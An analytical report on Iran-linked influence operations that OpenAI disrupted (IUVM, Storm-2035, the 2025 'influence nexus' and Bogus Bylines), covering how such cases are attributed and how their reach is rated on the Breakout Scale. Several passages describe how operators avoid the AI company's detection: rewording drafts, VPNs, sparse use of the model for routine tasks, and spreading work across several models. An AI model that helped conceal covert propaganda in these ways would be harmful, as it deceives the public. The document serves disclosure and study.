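# Iranian influence operations in OpenAI's threat reports: IUVM, the 2025 "influence nexus" and "Bogus Bylines"

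## How OpenAI reports influence operations and measures their reach

Since 2024 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, has published reports on people it has banned for misusing its models. Some wrote malware or ran scams, and others ran influence operations, several of which had links to Iran. The earliest Iranian case, from May 2024, concerns the International Union of Virtual Media (IUVM), an organisation that publishes pro-Iran content on its own websites. In February 2025 OpenAI described five accounts whose users had generated material for a second Iranian network, which Microsoft calls Storm-2035. The user of one account had also generated articles for an IUVM website, which linked the two operations. In October 2026 OpenAI reported "Bogus Bylines", an operation that pitched articles to real publications under the names of journalists who do not exist.

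An influence operation (IO) is a deceptive attempt to sway public opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. OpenAI gave a similar definition in *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) and used nearly the same wording in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). Because the deception concerns the source, a column that contains nothing false can still belong to an influence operation if its author is a persona, an invented identity with a name, a biography and often a photograph. The operator is the person running the persona, and may work for a state, a contractor or several clients at once.

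### How OpenAI lays out a case

Most of the case studies follow a fixed order. *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) explains that OpenAI adapted the "ABC" framework (actor, behaviour, content) of Graphika, a firm that analyses online networks. OpenAI often replaces "content" with "completions", the technical word for the text that a language model returns in answer to a prompt. The actor section covers who held the accounts and where they seem to have been. The behaviour section covers the operators' methods, such as the platforms they posted on and the people they pretended to be, and the completions section covers the themes and languages of the text. A final section, impact, covers how far the material spread.

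OpenAI has followed this order less strictly over time. In August 2026 it split the middle of its write-up of a Russian case into "AI activity" and "non-AI activity", because the operators had used ChatGPT mainly for social media posts promoting a website whose articles came from elsewhere. Influence operations usually include activity beyond their use of one chatbot. All five in the May 2024 report mixed AI-generated text with older kinds of material, such as posts written by people and copied memes.

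The actor section also contains the attribution, which gives OpenAI's reasons for linking the activity to a place, an organisation or a known operation, and its confidence in that link. OpenAI may be fairly sure of the place but know little about the organisation. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two groups of accounts that "likely" originated in China. OpenAI named a probable type of employer for one group, a private technology firm with provincial government clients, but could not establish the precise affiliation of the other group's operators. Words such as "likely" and "consistent with" indicate how confident OpenAI is in these passages, and a news summary can easily lose them.

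### What OpenAI can see, and what it cannot

According to OpenAI, operators mostly used its models after they had obtained internet access, email addresses and social media accounts, but before they posted anything. Email and internet providers see the earlier stage of an operation, social media platforms see the later one, and AI companies see the stage in between.

At that middle stage, the company has unique material. It can read prompts, outputs and any documents that users upload, and it holds data on accounts and connections. It can see when an operator writes instructions in Persian for a comment in Spanish, which readers of the comment could not know. Working hours can also be a clue. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a group that wrote its prompts in Chinese, worked mostly during business hours in mainland China and connected through VPNs, services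 that disguise a user's location. None of these clues is conclusive alone. Millions of people outside Iran speak Persian, and a VPN hides the user's location, which is what an investigator most wants to know.

Investigators usually link an account to a website by matching text. They take a passage that the model produced for the account and search for the same words on the open web. An identical copy of a long article is unlikely to be a coincidence, because the article could have been worded in so many ways. If the model produced the text before the website published it, the text very probably went from ChatGPT to the site, rather than the user pasting in something already online. If an operator rewords the text before publication, investigators have to compare meaning instead and judge how likely it is that one text came from the other. OpenAI used its own models for such a comparison in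 the case described in *Iranian influence nexus* (2025).

A match shows that the account's text reached the site. It does not show that the account's user runs the site, because a freelancer or contractor could have supplied the article, and it does not by itself show that the site is Iranian. Often another company or a researcher has already tied the site to Iran, and the match extends that finding to the ChatGPT account. If that finding were wrong, this part of OpenAI's attribution would be unsupported.

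OpenAI conceded in May 2024 that it does not always know how people distribute the content its products generate. It can search for copies, but it may miss those that are in private groups, on deleted pages or heavily edited. Its view is also incomplete when operators use other companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a growing number of actors who appeared to use several models, including a Russian operation that had ChatGPT write video prompts, apparently for another firm's model. It is even harder to tell from a chat log who pays for the work, unless the operators mention it. In the Russian case of August 2026, OpenAI could not determine how the operators in Russia were related to the real people in Israel who seemed to represent the same institute.

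Many prompts also look innocent, such as requests to translate a text or build a website. OpenAI calls this the "gray zone", and so it looks for patterns of behaviour across an account. An operator who uses ChatGPT rarely, and only for routine editing, therefore has a better chance of escaping notice.

### What outsiders can check

OpenAI chooses which cases to publish. It described the case studies in its October 2024 report as a sample of the activity it had disrupted, and by October 2025 it said it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. Outsiders cannot tell how representative these cases are, so the number of Iranian cases is a poor guide to how many Iranian operations exist. OpenAI also selects the evidence, publishing screenshots, a few translated posts and some totals, but rarely the prompts or account records behind them. Readers therefore have to take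 much of its account on trust, though the restraint is understandable, since fuller publication would expose users' data and show operators how they were caught.

OpenAI also has a stake in the findings. In May 2024 it said that the five operations had gained no significant audience through its services. That may well be right, since the posts attracted little engagement, but an outsider would need OpenAI's data to test it properly.

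Outsiders can check some parts of a case. OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024) ends with the domain names of five websites, which anyone could visit or look up in web archives. Microsoft had already reported on some of them. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, later confirmed that an Instagram account in the same case belonged to an Iranian network it had taken down earlier. This is the best kind of support available, because Meta works from its own records. The published accounts differ on the date of that takedown. OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024), the web version of the case, gives December 2022. The PDF version mentions a 2021 campaign and links to a Meta report from December 2021, which makes the earlier date more likely.

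Journalists can also trace an invented byline to the outlets that published it. Antoniuk (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that OpenAI did not identify the publications that ran the Bogus Bylines articles. Within weeks, Mina (2026) had named two outlets that carried one of the invented authors, Daily Kos and Middle East Monitor, in *Iran's Borrowed Faces*. A live article proves that a publication ran the piece under that name, but not that ChatGPT was used in writing it or that the user was in Iran. On those points, readers depend on OpenAI unless another company has identified the same network from its own data.

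### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI rates an operation's reach on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo set out in a 2020 Brookings paper, *The Breakout Scale*. Nimmo was then director of investigations at Graphika and later worked on OpenAI's threat reports. Researchers seldom know what an operation is trying to achieve and can hardly measure whether it changed anyone's mind, so Nimmo based the scale on where the content spreads, which they can observe.

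| Category | How far the content spreads |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Beyond social media, with amplification by mainstream media |
| 5 | Amplification by high-profile people, such as celebrities or political candidates |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence |

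Suppose an operation invents a local news site and publishes a false story about a polluted reservoir. Twenty fake accounts on X and Facebook share the link, and only the other fake accounts respond. The operation is in Category 2 because the story is on two platforms but has stayed inside one community. It reaches Category 3 when a real parents' group on Facebook and some anglers on X with no connection to the operation pick up the story. It reaches Category 4 when a regional newspaper prints an article based on the story. If a senator repeated the claim, the operation would reach Category 5, and an official order to close the reservoir would take it to Category 6.

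OpenAI words the lower categories a little differently from Nimmo. Its August 2024 report described Category 2 as activity on several platforms with no evidence that real people picked up or widely shared the content. For Category 3, OpenAI looks for signs that the content has broken out to authentic audiences. The emphasis on real people is sensible, because an operator can easily create the appearance of spread by setting up fake accounts in several communities.

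The categories do not measure audience size. A post that millions of people see on a single platform can remain in Category 2, while a story that a small newspaper repeats can reach Category 4. The categories also do not measure persuasion. Brookings presents this as an advantage because analysts can use the scale without measuring changes in the behaviour of the people targeted, and it does help with quick comparisons. A high rating therefore means that content spread beyond its starting point, but does not show that it worked.

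*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 paper, accepts the scale for campaigns that need to go viral but finds it limited for those that don't seek wide exposure. The paper cites Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, which made a similar point in 2025 after finding a commercial operation that used fake personas to promote political narratives for clients. An operator who spends months winning the trust of a small online group might do real damage while staying in Category 1.

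A rating is also a poor measure of what AI contributed. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that some AI-generated posts had drawn tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch drew almost none. The difference was most likely due to the popularity of the accounts that posted them. Operators' claims of success need checking too. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes how OpenAI investigated the impact that operators had claimed in their internal reports.

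### The Iran-linked cases, 2024–2026

OpenAI has published Iran-linked influence cases on six occasions. The web copies of its older case studies are dated the first of the month rather than the day the reports came out, so this report gives only the month for those.

- **30 May 2024:** IUVM, one of five operations that OpenAI reported together.
- **16 August 2024:** Storm-2035, in a separate announcement during the US presidential campaign.
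- **October 2024:** a fuller account of the same Storm-2035 activity.
- **February 2025:** five accounts linked to Storm-2035, one of them also to IUVM.
- **June 2025:** the return of Storm-2035, in OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025).
- **8 October 2026:** Bogus Bylines, alongside a Russian operation, in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*.

The reports in between add no further Iranian influence operation. No case title in the October 2025 or February 2026 report refers to Iran, the June 2026 report covers two Chinese clusters, and the August 2026 report covers a single Russian campaign. The sixteen-month gap is only in publication, since the earliest Bogus Bylines article that OpenAI found appeared in July 2025, according to Antoniuk. The reports also include Iranian hacking groups, such as CyberAv3ngers, which asked ChatGPT for the default passwords of industrial equipment,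 but these groups aim to break into systems rather than sway opinion.

Storm-2035 is the Iranian network that OpenAI has reported on most often. Microsoft exposed a set of its websites in August 2024, and OpenAI then found ChatGPT accounts that were writing articles for five sites posing as American news outlets, some progressive and some conservative. The same operators generated short comments in English and Spanish for about a dozen accounts on X and one on Instagram. They wrote about the war in Gaza and both sides of the US presidential election, and also about beauty and fashion, possibly to make the accounts look authentic. One user asked for an article arguing that Microsoft's exposure of the network proved Iran's cyber operations were more effective than Russia's or China's. Most of the posts OpenAI found received few or no likes, shares or comments, and the company placed the operation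 at the low end of Category 2. By June 2025 the network was active again, with operators writing prompts in Persian and asking for about a dozen posts at a time for X accounts that posed as residents of the United States, Britain, Ireland and Venezuela. A typical post drew between 150 and 350 views and no likes, shares or comments, and OpenAI rated this activity Category 1.

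## IUVM in the May 2024 report

When OpenAI banned accounts linked to the International Union of Virtual Media (IUVM) in 2024, it built on almost six years of research into the organisation. Social media companies had repeatedly removed IUVM's accounts, and the US government had seized its main websites and sanctioned it. These measures help explain why IUVM was reaching so few people.

### What IUVM was

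In August 2018 the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council think tank in Washington, examined IUVM's statute, which anyone could download from iuvm.org. According to DFRLab's *#TrollTracker* (2018), the statute gave Tehran as the headquarters and listed donations, fundraising and unnamed "other organizations" as the group's sources of money. It also referred repeatedly to "global arrogance", a phrase that Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader at the time, had used in an essay on geopolitics. The website dated the group's launch to 2015.

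The group ran at least ten websites, including iuvmpress.com for articles, iuvmtv.com for video and iuvmpixel.com for cartoons. IUVM Press presented its articles as its own but copied many of them, mostly without credit and most often from Press TV, Iran's English-language state broadcaster. DFRLab found that copies regularly appeared within two hours of the original.

Other websites then copied the articles from IUVM and credited it. In January 2018 Liberty Front Press, which posed as an American news site, credited IUVM for a story on the Syrian army's advances. A Reuters investigation, published in The National as *Iranian political influence operation bigger than previously thought*, traced the text to two reports by Fars, an Iranian news agency. A reader who checked the credit would have found an obscure media union instead of Fars.

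### Exposure in 2018

The exposure began on 21 August 2018, when the security company FireEye published *Suspected Iranian Influence Operation*, a report on a different set of sites that included Liberty Front Press and similar outlets. FireEye attributed the activity to Iranian actors with "moderate confidence", citing website registration data, social media accounts tied to Iranian phone numbers and content that suited Iran's interests. Facebook announced at the same time that it was removing more than 600 accounts.

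A week later Reuters connected IUVM to this network. Its reporters had found ten more sites and dozens of social media accounts, operating in 11 languages, and they asked FireEye and the Israeli firm ClearSky to check the technical evidence. FireEye found that iuvmpress.com was registered in January 2015 with the same email address as two sites already identified as Iranian-run. ClearSky found several IUVM sites on the same server as another site in the operation. These technical links are stronger evidence than the content of the articles, because many people with no connection to Tehran share its view of Israel or Saudi Arabia.

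A second investigation that November, Reuters' *How Iran spreads disinformation around the world*, counted at least 70 websites in the network that republished IUVM's material. One of them, Nile Net Online, claimed to have offices on Cairo's Tahrir Square and gave 0123456789 as a contact number. It had more than 115,000 followers across three platforms.

DFRLab said that IUVM's sites were definitely pro-regime and "may well be regime-linked", but it could not identify the operators.

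### Takedowns, seizures and sanctions

IUVM's social media following shrank quickly after 2018. Graphika's April 2020 study *IUVM Turns to Coronavirus*, by Nimmo, François and colleagues, tracked the decline. In August 2018, Facebook removed Iranian accounts and pages with about 200,000 followers in total, a figure that covers the wider network as well as IUVM. Google closed IUVM's YouTube channel that month, and in October Twitter published more than a million tweets from IUVM-associated accounts it had taken down. The new accounts that Graphika found in early 2020 had fewer than 5,000 followers in total. Two of them, "Ethiopianow" and "Durban Daily", posed as local African news pages but posted, one minute apart, the same photographs of Iranians voting.

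The content had changed less. IUVM still freely copied other outlets' articles, sometimes with a new headline. It ran a Reuters report about a locked-down nursing home in Washington state under the headline "US in panic amid first coronavirus death". Its own articles, written in what Graphika called clumsy English, accused the United States of creating the virus.

IUVM then lost its main websites. On 7 October 2020 the US government seized 92 domain names that it said Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) had used for propaganda. The legal grounds, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Used by Iran’s Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps*, were mainly that the IRGC had violated sanctions by using American domain services without a licence. FBI agent Aaron Stewart names iuvmpress.com, iuvmtv.com, iuvmtech.com and iuvm.org among the 92 in *Affidavit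 in Support of Application for Seizure Warrant*.

Stewart was applying for a second warrant, which a court issued on 3 November. The application covered 29 domains, including a Syrian IUVM site and iuvmpixel.com, where records showed logins from Iranian internet addresses. The U.S. Department of Justice announced these seizures in *United States Seizes 27 Additional Domain Names* (2020), but the announcement also quotes an official who spoke of 29, so it is not certain that the government seized both IUVM sites.

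On 22 October, between the two seizures, the U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Iranian Entities for Attempted Election Interference* described IUVM as owned or controlled by the Qods Force, the branch of the IRGC that operates abroad. This is a much firmer claim than DFRLab or Graphika had made, but the announcement gives no evidence for it.

### What the ChatGPT accounts produced

OpenAI's *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024), the full report behind the announcement of 30 May, devotes three pages to the IUVM case. OpenAI banned "a small number" of accounts whose users had generated and proofread articles, headlines and website tags in English and French. The text appeared on iuvmpress.co, an address one letter shorter than the one the FBI had seized. OpenAI also listed the domain iuvmarchive.org.

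IUVM addressed a global audience with the same themes it had pushed since 2018. The articles typically attacked the United States and Israel and praised Iran, the Palestinians and the "Axis of Resistance", a term Iran and its allies use for the governments and armed groups that side with Iran against those two countries. One archived article that OpenAI linked to was about Iran's missile exports to Russia.

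OpenAI's descriptions of the work differ slightly. The case study refers to generating and proofreading, but the summary at the top of the web version, OpenAI's *IUVM* (2024), refers to generating and translating. If the users were generating articles from short prompts, the model did most of the writing, but if they were mainly translating, people had written the articles, perhaps in Persian, and the model only translated them into English and French. OpenAI published none of the prompts, so readers cannot tell how common each practice was.

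In either case, IUVM had moved some way from its old method of copying articles. In 2018, DFRLab could expose the copying by searching for a sentence from IUVM Press and finding it on Press TV. This check does not work on newly generated articles because they have no earlier original.

### What the timing and the tags show

Matching text connected the accounts to the website. The users typically created articles the day before iuvmpress.co published them, which suggests that they were writing to the site's schedule. This timing makes it less likely that IUVM was copying articles from an unconnected blogger who used ChatGPT, but the articles could still have come from a freelancer working for the site.

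The tags link the accounts more closely to the people running the site. Tags are keywords under an article that help readers and search engines find related pieces, and an editor normally adds them last, once the article is in the publishing system. The model generated the IUVM tags immediately before publication, so the person or software that put the article online probably requested them, and an outside writer is less likely to have done so.

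On one article, the first two tags included the model's reply to the request. OpenAI called this "suggestive of automation (or poor proofreading)", and both explanations are plausible. A program that put the model's whole response into the tag field would also publish any opening sentence that came before the list of keywords. A hurried editor could produce the same result by pasting in the whole reply.

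The timing makes automation somewhat more likely, since a program would request tags at the same point for every article. Knowing how often the mistake happened would help settle the question, because a program with this flaw should repeat it whenever the model adds an introduction. OpenAI's report is inconsistent about the frequency. In the case study, OpenAI mentions one occasion, but earlier in the report it writes that the tags "sometimes" included such messages.

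The leaked reply is also the only evidence in the case that an outsider could have found without OpenAI's help. A visitor to the page could tell from the tags that a language model had written them, but not who had used the model or who had written the article above them.

### "Linked to people associated with"

OpenAI described the accounts as "linked to people associated with" IUVM, which it called "an Iranian entity". It did not say that these people were IUVM employees or that IUVM directed them. It also gave no location, connection data or prompt language for the accounts. As far as readers can tell, the Iranian attribution therefore depends on what others had already established about IUVM.

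OpenAI did not name a state body either, although the Treasury had named the Qods Force four years earlier. OpenAI linked to the Treasury's announcement, but as its source for the FBI's domain seizures, which the announcement does not mention. In the same report, it cited Meta and the FBI on links between Spamouflage, a Chinese operation, and Chinese law enforcement. It did not explain why it treated IUVM differently. The caution is still defensible, because a finding from 2020 might no longer have held in 2024.

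The case study is also vague about what the deception was. OpenAI said that all five operations in the report tried to deceive people about who they were or what they wanted. Yet the IUVM section describes no invented authors or disguised accounts, and the social media accounts it lists carried IUVM's own name. If the Treasury was right, a branch of the Iranian military was deceiving people by posing as an independent media union. Without that finding, the May 2024 evidence looks more like open propaganda written with undisclosed help from AI.

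### Reach in May 2024

On 23 May 2024, the IUVM accounts that OpenAI found had 10 followers on TikTok, 76 on VKontakte and 274 on Odnoklassniki. VKontakte and Odnoklassniki are Russian social networks, which makes them an odd choice for reaching readers of English and French. IUVM may have used them because Facebook, Google and Twitter kept removing its accounts. The total of 360 followers is far below the roughly 5,000 in 2020, but OpenAI's count covered only accounts with IUVM branding, while Graphika's earlier count also included disguised ones. OpenAI put the operation in Category 2 of the Breakout Scale.

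These figures cover only IUVM's social media activity, the weaker part of its operation. OpenAI gave no traffic data for the website, a serious omission for an organisation that Graphika described as centred on websites rather than social media. People could have reached iuvmpress.co through search engines, and other sites could have republished its articles, as dozens had done in 2018. OpenAI did not say whether it looked for such copies. The low rating is probably still right, since a widely read site would normally leave some trace on social media.

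### Nimmo's argument about distribution

Ben Nimmo, who wrote the May 2024 report, had already assessed IUVM twice. As a fellow at DFRLab in 2018, he told Reuters that the Iranian operation relied on "quantity, not quality", and Graphika's 2020 study lists him as first author. His experience makes his judgement well informed, but it also means that the three assessments are not independent.

In 2024 Nimmo argued that AI helps an influence operation produce more text with fewer language errors but does not help it find an audience. Axios' *OpenAI says its tools were used in foreign influence campaigns* (2024) reports that he considered spreading into the mainstream to be still the toughest part. In an NPR interview that appears in Michigan Public's *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations*, he said that operators would struggle without a credible way of putting content in front of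 people. The report makes the same distinction between "effort and effect", finding that the networks produced more but real people did not respond more.

IUVM fits this argument, at least on the surface. Its English had been poor in 2020, so a model that writes fluently could clearly improve it. The effect on volume is harder to judge because OpenAI did not count the articles. OpenAI's announcement says all five operations produced more text with fewer errors than people could have managed alone, while the full report says only that some seemed to want quality and others quantity. IUVM had never lacked volume, since it could copy Press TV for free. It lacked a following in 2024, and using ChatGPT did not change that.

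IUVM is a weak test of the argument, however, because it had lost its large social media accounts and its best-known domains before it used OpenAI's models. A small audience was to be expected whether or not AI helps with distribution. A better test would compare the site's traffic before and after the users began generating articles, but OpenAI published neither the traffic nor the starting date. An operation that still had its channels when it adopted AI would also be a better test. The IUVM case supports only the narrower finding that fluent text did not rebuild a lost audience.

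The argument also treats writing and distribution as separate, but they overlap. Part of IUVM's distribution in 2018 came from other websites that chose to carry its articles. Most of these partners were in the same network and accepted clumsy writing, but an independent editor would be more likely to accept a well-written article that does not already appear on Press TV. Better writing could therefore bring an operation readers it could not reach on its own. OpenAI reported no sign of this for IUVM in 2024, but Nimmo warned NPR against complacency because operations that fail for years can suddenly break out if nobody is watching. IUVM kept publishing, and by February 2025 OpenAI had found another ChatGPT user writing for one of IUVM's websites.

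## The February 2025 link between IUVM and Storm-2035

The same user also wrote for a French-language site that researchers had tied to Storm-2035, and OpenAI knew of no earlier public report connecting the two sites. OpenAI titled the case "Iranian influence nexus". It used "nexus" loosely, to ask whether Iranian operations cooperate by having one operator work for several networks that look separate from outside. In a later Chinese case, OpenAI found an X account in one operation posting images that another operation's accounts had already shared. OpenAI judged this too little to establish a connection, but wrote that the overlap reinforced the impression of a nexus.

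### The five accounts and their outlets

OpenAI banned five ChatGPT accounts, whose users had generated a small number of posts and articles.

| ChatGPT account | What the model wrote | Where it appeared | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Long articles | al-sarira.com | Storm-2035 |
| 2 and 3 | Posts for X | al-Sarira's X account and two other X accounts | Storm-2035 |
| 4 | A few Spanish articles | lalinearoja.net | Storm-2035 |
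| 5 | Occasional French texts | critiquepolitique.com | Storm-2035 |
| 5 | English articles | iuvmpress.co | IUVM |

The overview at the front of OpenAI's report differs slightly from the case study. It describes one account as producing both tweets and articles for the two operations, while the case study attributes the tweets to other accounts. The case study is more detailed, so it is probably more accurate.

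"Storm-2035" has a wider meaning here than it had at first. Microsoft's *Iran steps into US election 2024 with cyber-enabled influence operations* (2024) gave the name to four websites aimed at American voters. Microsoft described them as part of a broader campaign, active since at least 2020, with more than a dozen covert news sites in French, Spanish, Arabic and English. The names al-Sarira, La Línea Roja and Critique Politique come from a list of 19 domains that FDD (2024), a Washington research institute focused on national security, published a month later, not from Microsoft's report. FDD grouped the sites by their shared hosting servers, patterns in the email addresses behind them, and links to social media pages that do not exist.

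FDD only summarized these indicators, so readers cannot tell which apply to critiquepolitique.com. Its list also leaves out iuvmpress.co. The overlap therefore depends on FDD's grouping as well as OpenAI's account data. If critiquepolitique.com belonged to someone else, the fifth account would no longer connect IUVM to Storm-2035.

The only evidence OpenAI published linking the five accounts to one another is where their text appeared. The people writing for al-Sarira may have had no contact with IUVM.

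### What one account for two operations could mean

In February 2025, OpenAI reported a "potential previously unreported relationship, at least on the operator level" between IUVM and Storm-2035, and called the overlap "small and isolated". One person may have done work for both operations, and OpenAI left open whether anyone above that person had arranged it.

A single organisation could be running both operations, with a staff writer who knew French and English supplying whichever site needed articles. The accounts that OpenAI banned in May 2024 for writing IUVM's articles also worked in those two languages, which is weak evidence that this user belonged to IUVM and helped the other site with its French. But the other four accounts served only Storm-2035 outlets, and a shared newsroom should have produced more overlap than one user's output. Still, five accounts are a very small sample,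 and both operations probably had writers who never used ChatGPT.

The two organisations could also be separate but cooperate by lending each other staff or exchanging articles. OpenAI raised this possibility when it asked about a "nexus of cooperation". The account data are consistent with this, but equally consistent with a freelancer working for both.

The explanation that requires the fewest assumptions is that a freelancer or contractor worked for both operations. Someone who writes or translates political articles for money can have two clients who don't know about each other. The French texts were only occasional, which looks more like piecework than a staff job.

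Several people may also have shared the login. In the same report, OpenAI suspected that an account in a Chinese surveillance case was shared, but it did not suggest this in the Iranian case. People who share a login usually know each other, so the two operations would still have some connection, unless both users had rented access from the same reseller.

OpenAI may be able to narrow down the possible explanations. Two people sharing a login would probably differ in their hours, their connections and the way they phrased prompts, and a freelancer's account might contain work for other clients. OpenAI published none of these details. A shared freelancer is the simplest explanation based on the account data alone, but separate research gives some reason to suspect higher-level coordination.

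### Other research on the link

Five months before OpenAI's report, Linvill and Warren (2024), in *What's Hiding Under the Kilt?*, had connected iuvmpress.co to the Storm-2035 websites in a different way. The two Clemson University researchers examined notourwar.com, which is on FDD's list and shares an IP address with three of the sites Microsoft had exposed. On 16 November 2023, notourwar.com published an apparently fabricated story claiming that American officers at Souda Bay, a naval base in Crete, had revealed secret US help for Israeli targeting in Gaza. Four days later, iuvmpress.co ran it word for word. Over the following day, the story spread to sites that presented themselves as Indonesian, Nigerian and Italian.

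OpenAI was therefore right that its particular pair of websites was new, but the relationship between the two operations was not entirely unreported.

IUVM had copied other outlets' articles for years, so a verbatim copy alone is weak evidence of a link. The obscurity of the original is stronger evidence. Linvill and Warren could not find the story anywhere before notourwar.com ran it, and only two groups of X accounts spread it. One group began sharing links, with comments in Persian, on the day IUVM published its copy. An IUVM editor could have found the article through those links, but Linvill and Warren thought the IRGC had most probably organised the whole chain.

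Linvill and Warren also traced an odd phrase, "Olympics with the taste of blood", to iuvmarchive.org. Shortly after it appeared there, a network of more than 80 X accounts posing as British citizens used it against Israeli athletes at the Paris Games. The researchers found almost no other use of the phrase. Both sets of operators could have picked up a Persian slogan and translated it literally, but the phrase could equally have come from shared instructions.

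Later studies place Storm-2035 under the IRGC. *From Texas to Tehran* (Murray and Linvill, 2026) describes at least 62 accounts as IRGC-affiliated. *Irish unity, Palestine and Soleimani* (O'Connor, 2026) examines four accounts from the same network that posed as people from Belfast, and calls Storm-2035 an IRGC-affiliated operation. The US Treasury had already placed IUVM under the IRGC's Qods Force, so the IRGC may have controlled both operations.

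That reasoning risks being circular. In 2024 Linvill and Warren attributed the British network they studied to the IRGC largely because of its connections to IUVM, so their attribution is not independent evidence that the two are connected. Even if the attribution to the IRGC is correct, the operations could belong to separate units that rarely work together.

No one outside OpenAI has yet confirmed its finding about the fifth account. O'Connor does not discuss IUVM, and neither does OpenAI in its June 2025 case study on the return of Storm-2035. By then the operators seemed to be trying harder to keep their workstreams separate, which would make a similar overlap more difficult to spot. The lack of a second reported overlap is therefore weak evidence against the link.

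### The rewritten articles

The user of the fifth account seems to have generated articles with ChatGPT and reworded them before publication. OpenAI used its own models to compare the meaning of the generated and published texts. According to this analysis, the published version was "highly likely a rewrite".

Such a comparison can detect the same claims, examples and quotations in the same order under different wording. It can also produce false matches, because two writers with the same politics who cover the same event will make many of the same points. OpenAI published neither the two texts nor the models' ratings of unrelated articles on the same subject, which an outsider would want to see when judging the match. It also did not say clearly which site's articles the user had reworded. If they were the French ones, the account's connection to critiquepolitique.com would depend on a model's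 judgement of similarity instead of identical wording, and the overlap would be less certain.

OpenAI suggested that the operator was using several rewrites, "possibly to evade detection". The suspicion is reasonable, since a search for identical passages would miss reworded text. OpenAI had also exposed iuvmpress.co in May 2024, so anyone writing for the site had a reason to be careful. However, the operator used one ChatGPT account for both operations, which a careful operator would probably not have done.

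Ordinary editing could produce similar differences without any intention to deceive OpenAI. An editor might shorten a draft, correct stiff French or add a newer quotation. Publishing software could also have changed the text. Microsoft found that the operators of Storm-2035's American-facing sites were probably using AI tools to rephrase articles stolen from US publications, which brought in search traffic and hid the original source. If critiquepolitique.com used similar tools, they might have reworded a ChatGPT draft along with the site's other articles.

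The kind of edits made would help distinguish these explanations. Edits that corrected errors or cut length would suggest normal newsroom work, while edits that replaced nearly every phrase without improving the text would suggest concealment. Knowing whether the rewording began only after OpenAI's first bans would also help.

### The language-teaching clue

Some of the banned accounts produced influence content only occasionally. Their users more often asked for help designing materials to teach English and Spanish as foreign languages. OpenAI noted this because investigators had publicly attributed earlier Iranian activity to people who had taught English.

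The link leads to Meta's *December 2021 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021), which describes the removal of eight Facebook accounts and 126 Instagram accounts whose operators posed as locals in England and Scotland. They posted in favour of Scottish independence, sometimes misspelling their own hashtags, and tried to contact policymakers. About 77,000 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts. Meta traced the network to individuals in Iran, some of whom had a background in teaching English as a foreign language.

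Teachers all over the world use ChatGPT to prepare lessons, so the clue would mean almost nothing for an account picked at random. It means more here because OpenAI had already matched these accounts to Iranian outlets.

Ben Nimmo, then at Meta, told reporters that Iranian operations were "not a monolithic environment", according to Gulf News' *Facebook parent Meta removes network of fake accounts linked to Iran*. Nimmo and Agranovich (2022), in *Recapping Our 2022 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Enforcements*, later wrote that Meta had traced the Iranian networks it removed between 2018 and 2020 mostly to government-related bodies, particularly state media. From early 2021, it traced them to smaller groups, such as academics and people who had taught English, with no apparent link to a larger state entity. Nimmo and Agranovich suggested that different groups in Iran might have begun to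 run campaigns, or that the operators might have become better at hiding whom they worked for.

Both possibilities remain open for the 2025 accounts. Someone who spends most of the week preparing lessons and occasionally writes a pro-Iranian article looks like a part-timer, which favours the freelancer explanation, though a part-timer can also work for a state body. OpenAI did not say whether the fifth account was used to request lesson materials. The lessons were in English and Spanish, while the fifth account's articles were in English and French, so the teacher and the person who wrote for both operations may well be different people.

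### Content and reach

The material resembled what both operations had published before. It was typically pro-Palestinian, pro-Hamas and pro-Iran, and hostile to Israel and the United States. When the government of Bashar al-Assad, Iran's ally in Syria, collapsed in December 2024, the operators generated content that praised Assad and denied reports that he was unpopular there. These shared themes are weak evidence of a link, since any operation that supported Tehran would have promoted similar views.

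On 16 January 2025, al-Sarira's X account had 157 followers and followed 895 accounts. A typical post received fewer than ten interactions, if any. OpenAI placed the activity at the low end of Category 2 on the Breakout Scale.

Linvill and Warren had objected to judging an operation by its typical post. Most posts in the British network they studied also drew little response, but many went viral, and the network collected more than 3.2 million likes in total. The objection matters little for the al-Sarira figures, because a widely shared post would normally have brought the account more than 157 followers. It matters more for the other outlets, because OpenAI gave no follower counts for the two remaining X accounts and no readership figures for any of the four websites.

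## Bogus Bylines: invented journalists in real publications, 2025–2026

The operators of Bogus Bylines offered their articles to publications that already had readers, whereas IUVM and the Storm-2035 outlets published on their own websites and had to attract readers. Between July 2025 and October 2026, almost 100 articles appeared under the names of seven invented journalists. The campaign mainly concerned the US-Iran conflict and, to a lesser degree, American politics. Publication picked up in March 2026, according to Mina, after a war involving Iran, Israel and the United States broke out.

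### Preparing an article for an editor

The operators wrote most of their prompts in Persian and used VPNs to reach ChatGPT. They already had a draft in English when they consulted the model. According to Mina, they asked ChatGPT to assess the draft against a particular outlet's submission guidelines, reviewed its suggested changes and then asked for a covering email to the editor. A small newsroom with little time for editing has good reason to welcome an article that already fits its requirements. The operators could also adapt a draft for another outlet with little extra work.

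The origin of the drafts is less clear. Someone may have written them in English or translated them from Persian, or another company's model may have generated them. News reports differ on how much ChatGPT contributed. Antoniuk writes that the operators used it to improve lengthy articles. Сизов (2026), in *Іранські фейки, що створені ШІ, ативно публікуються в американських інтернет-виданнях*, a Ukrainian article apparently based on Washington Post reporting, calls the articles AI-generated. Antoniuk's wording fits the workflow better because the operators supplied their own drafts.

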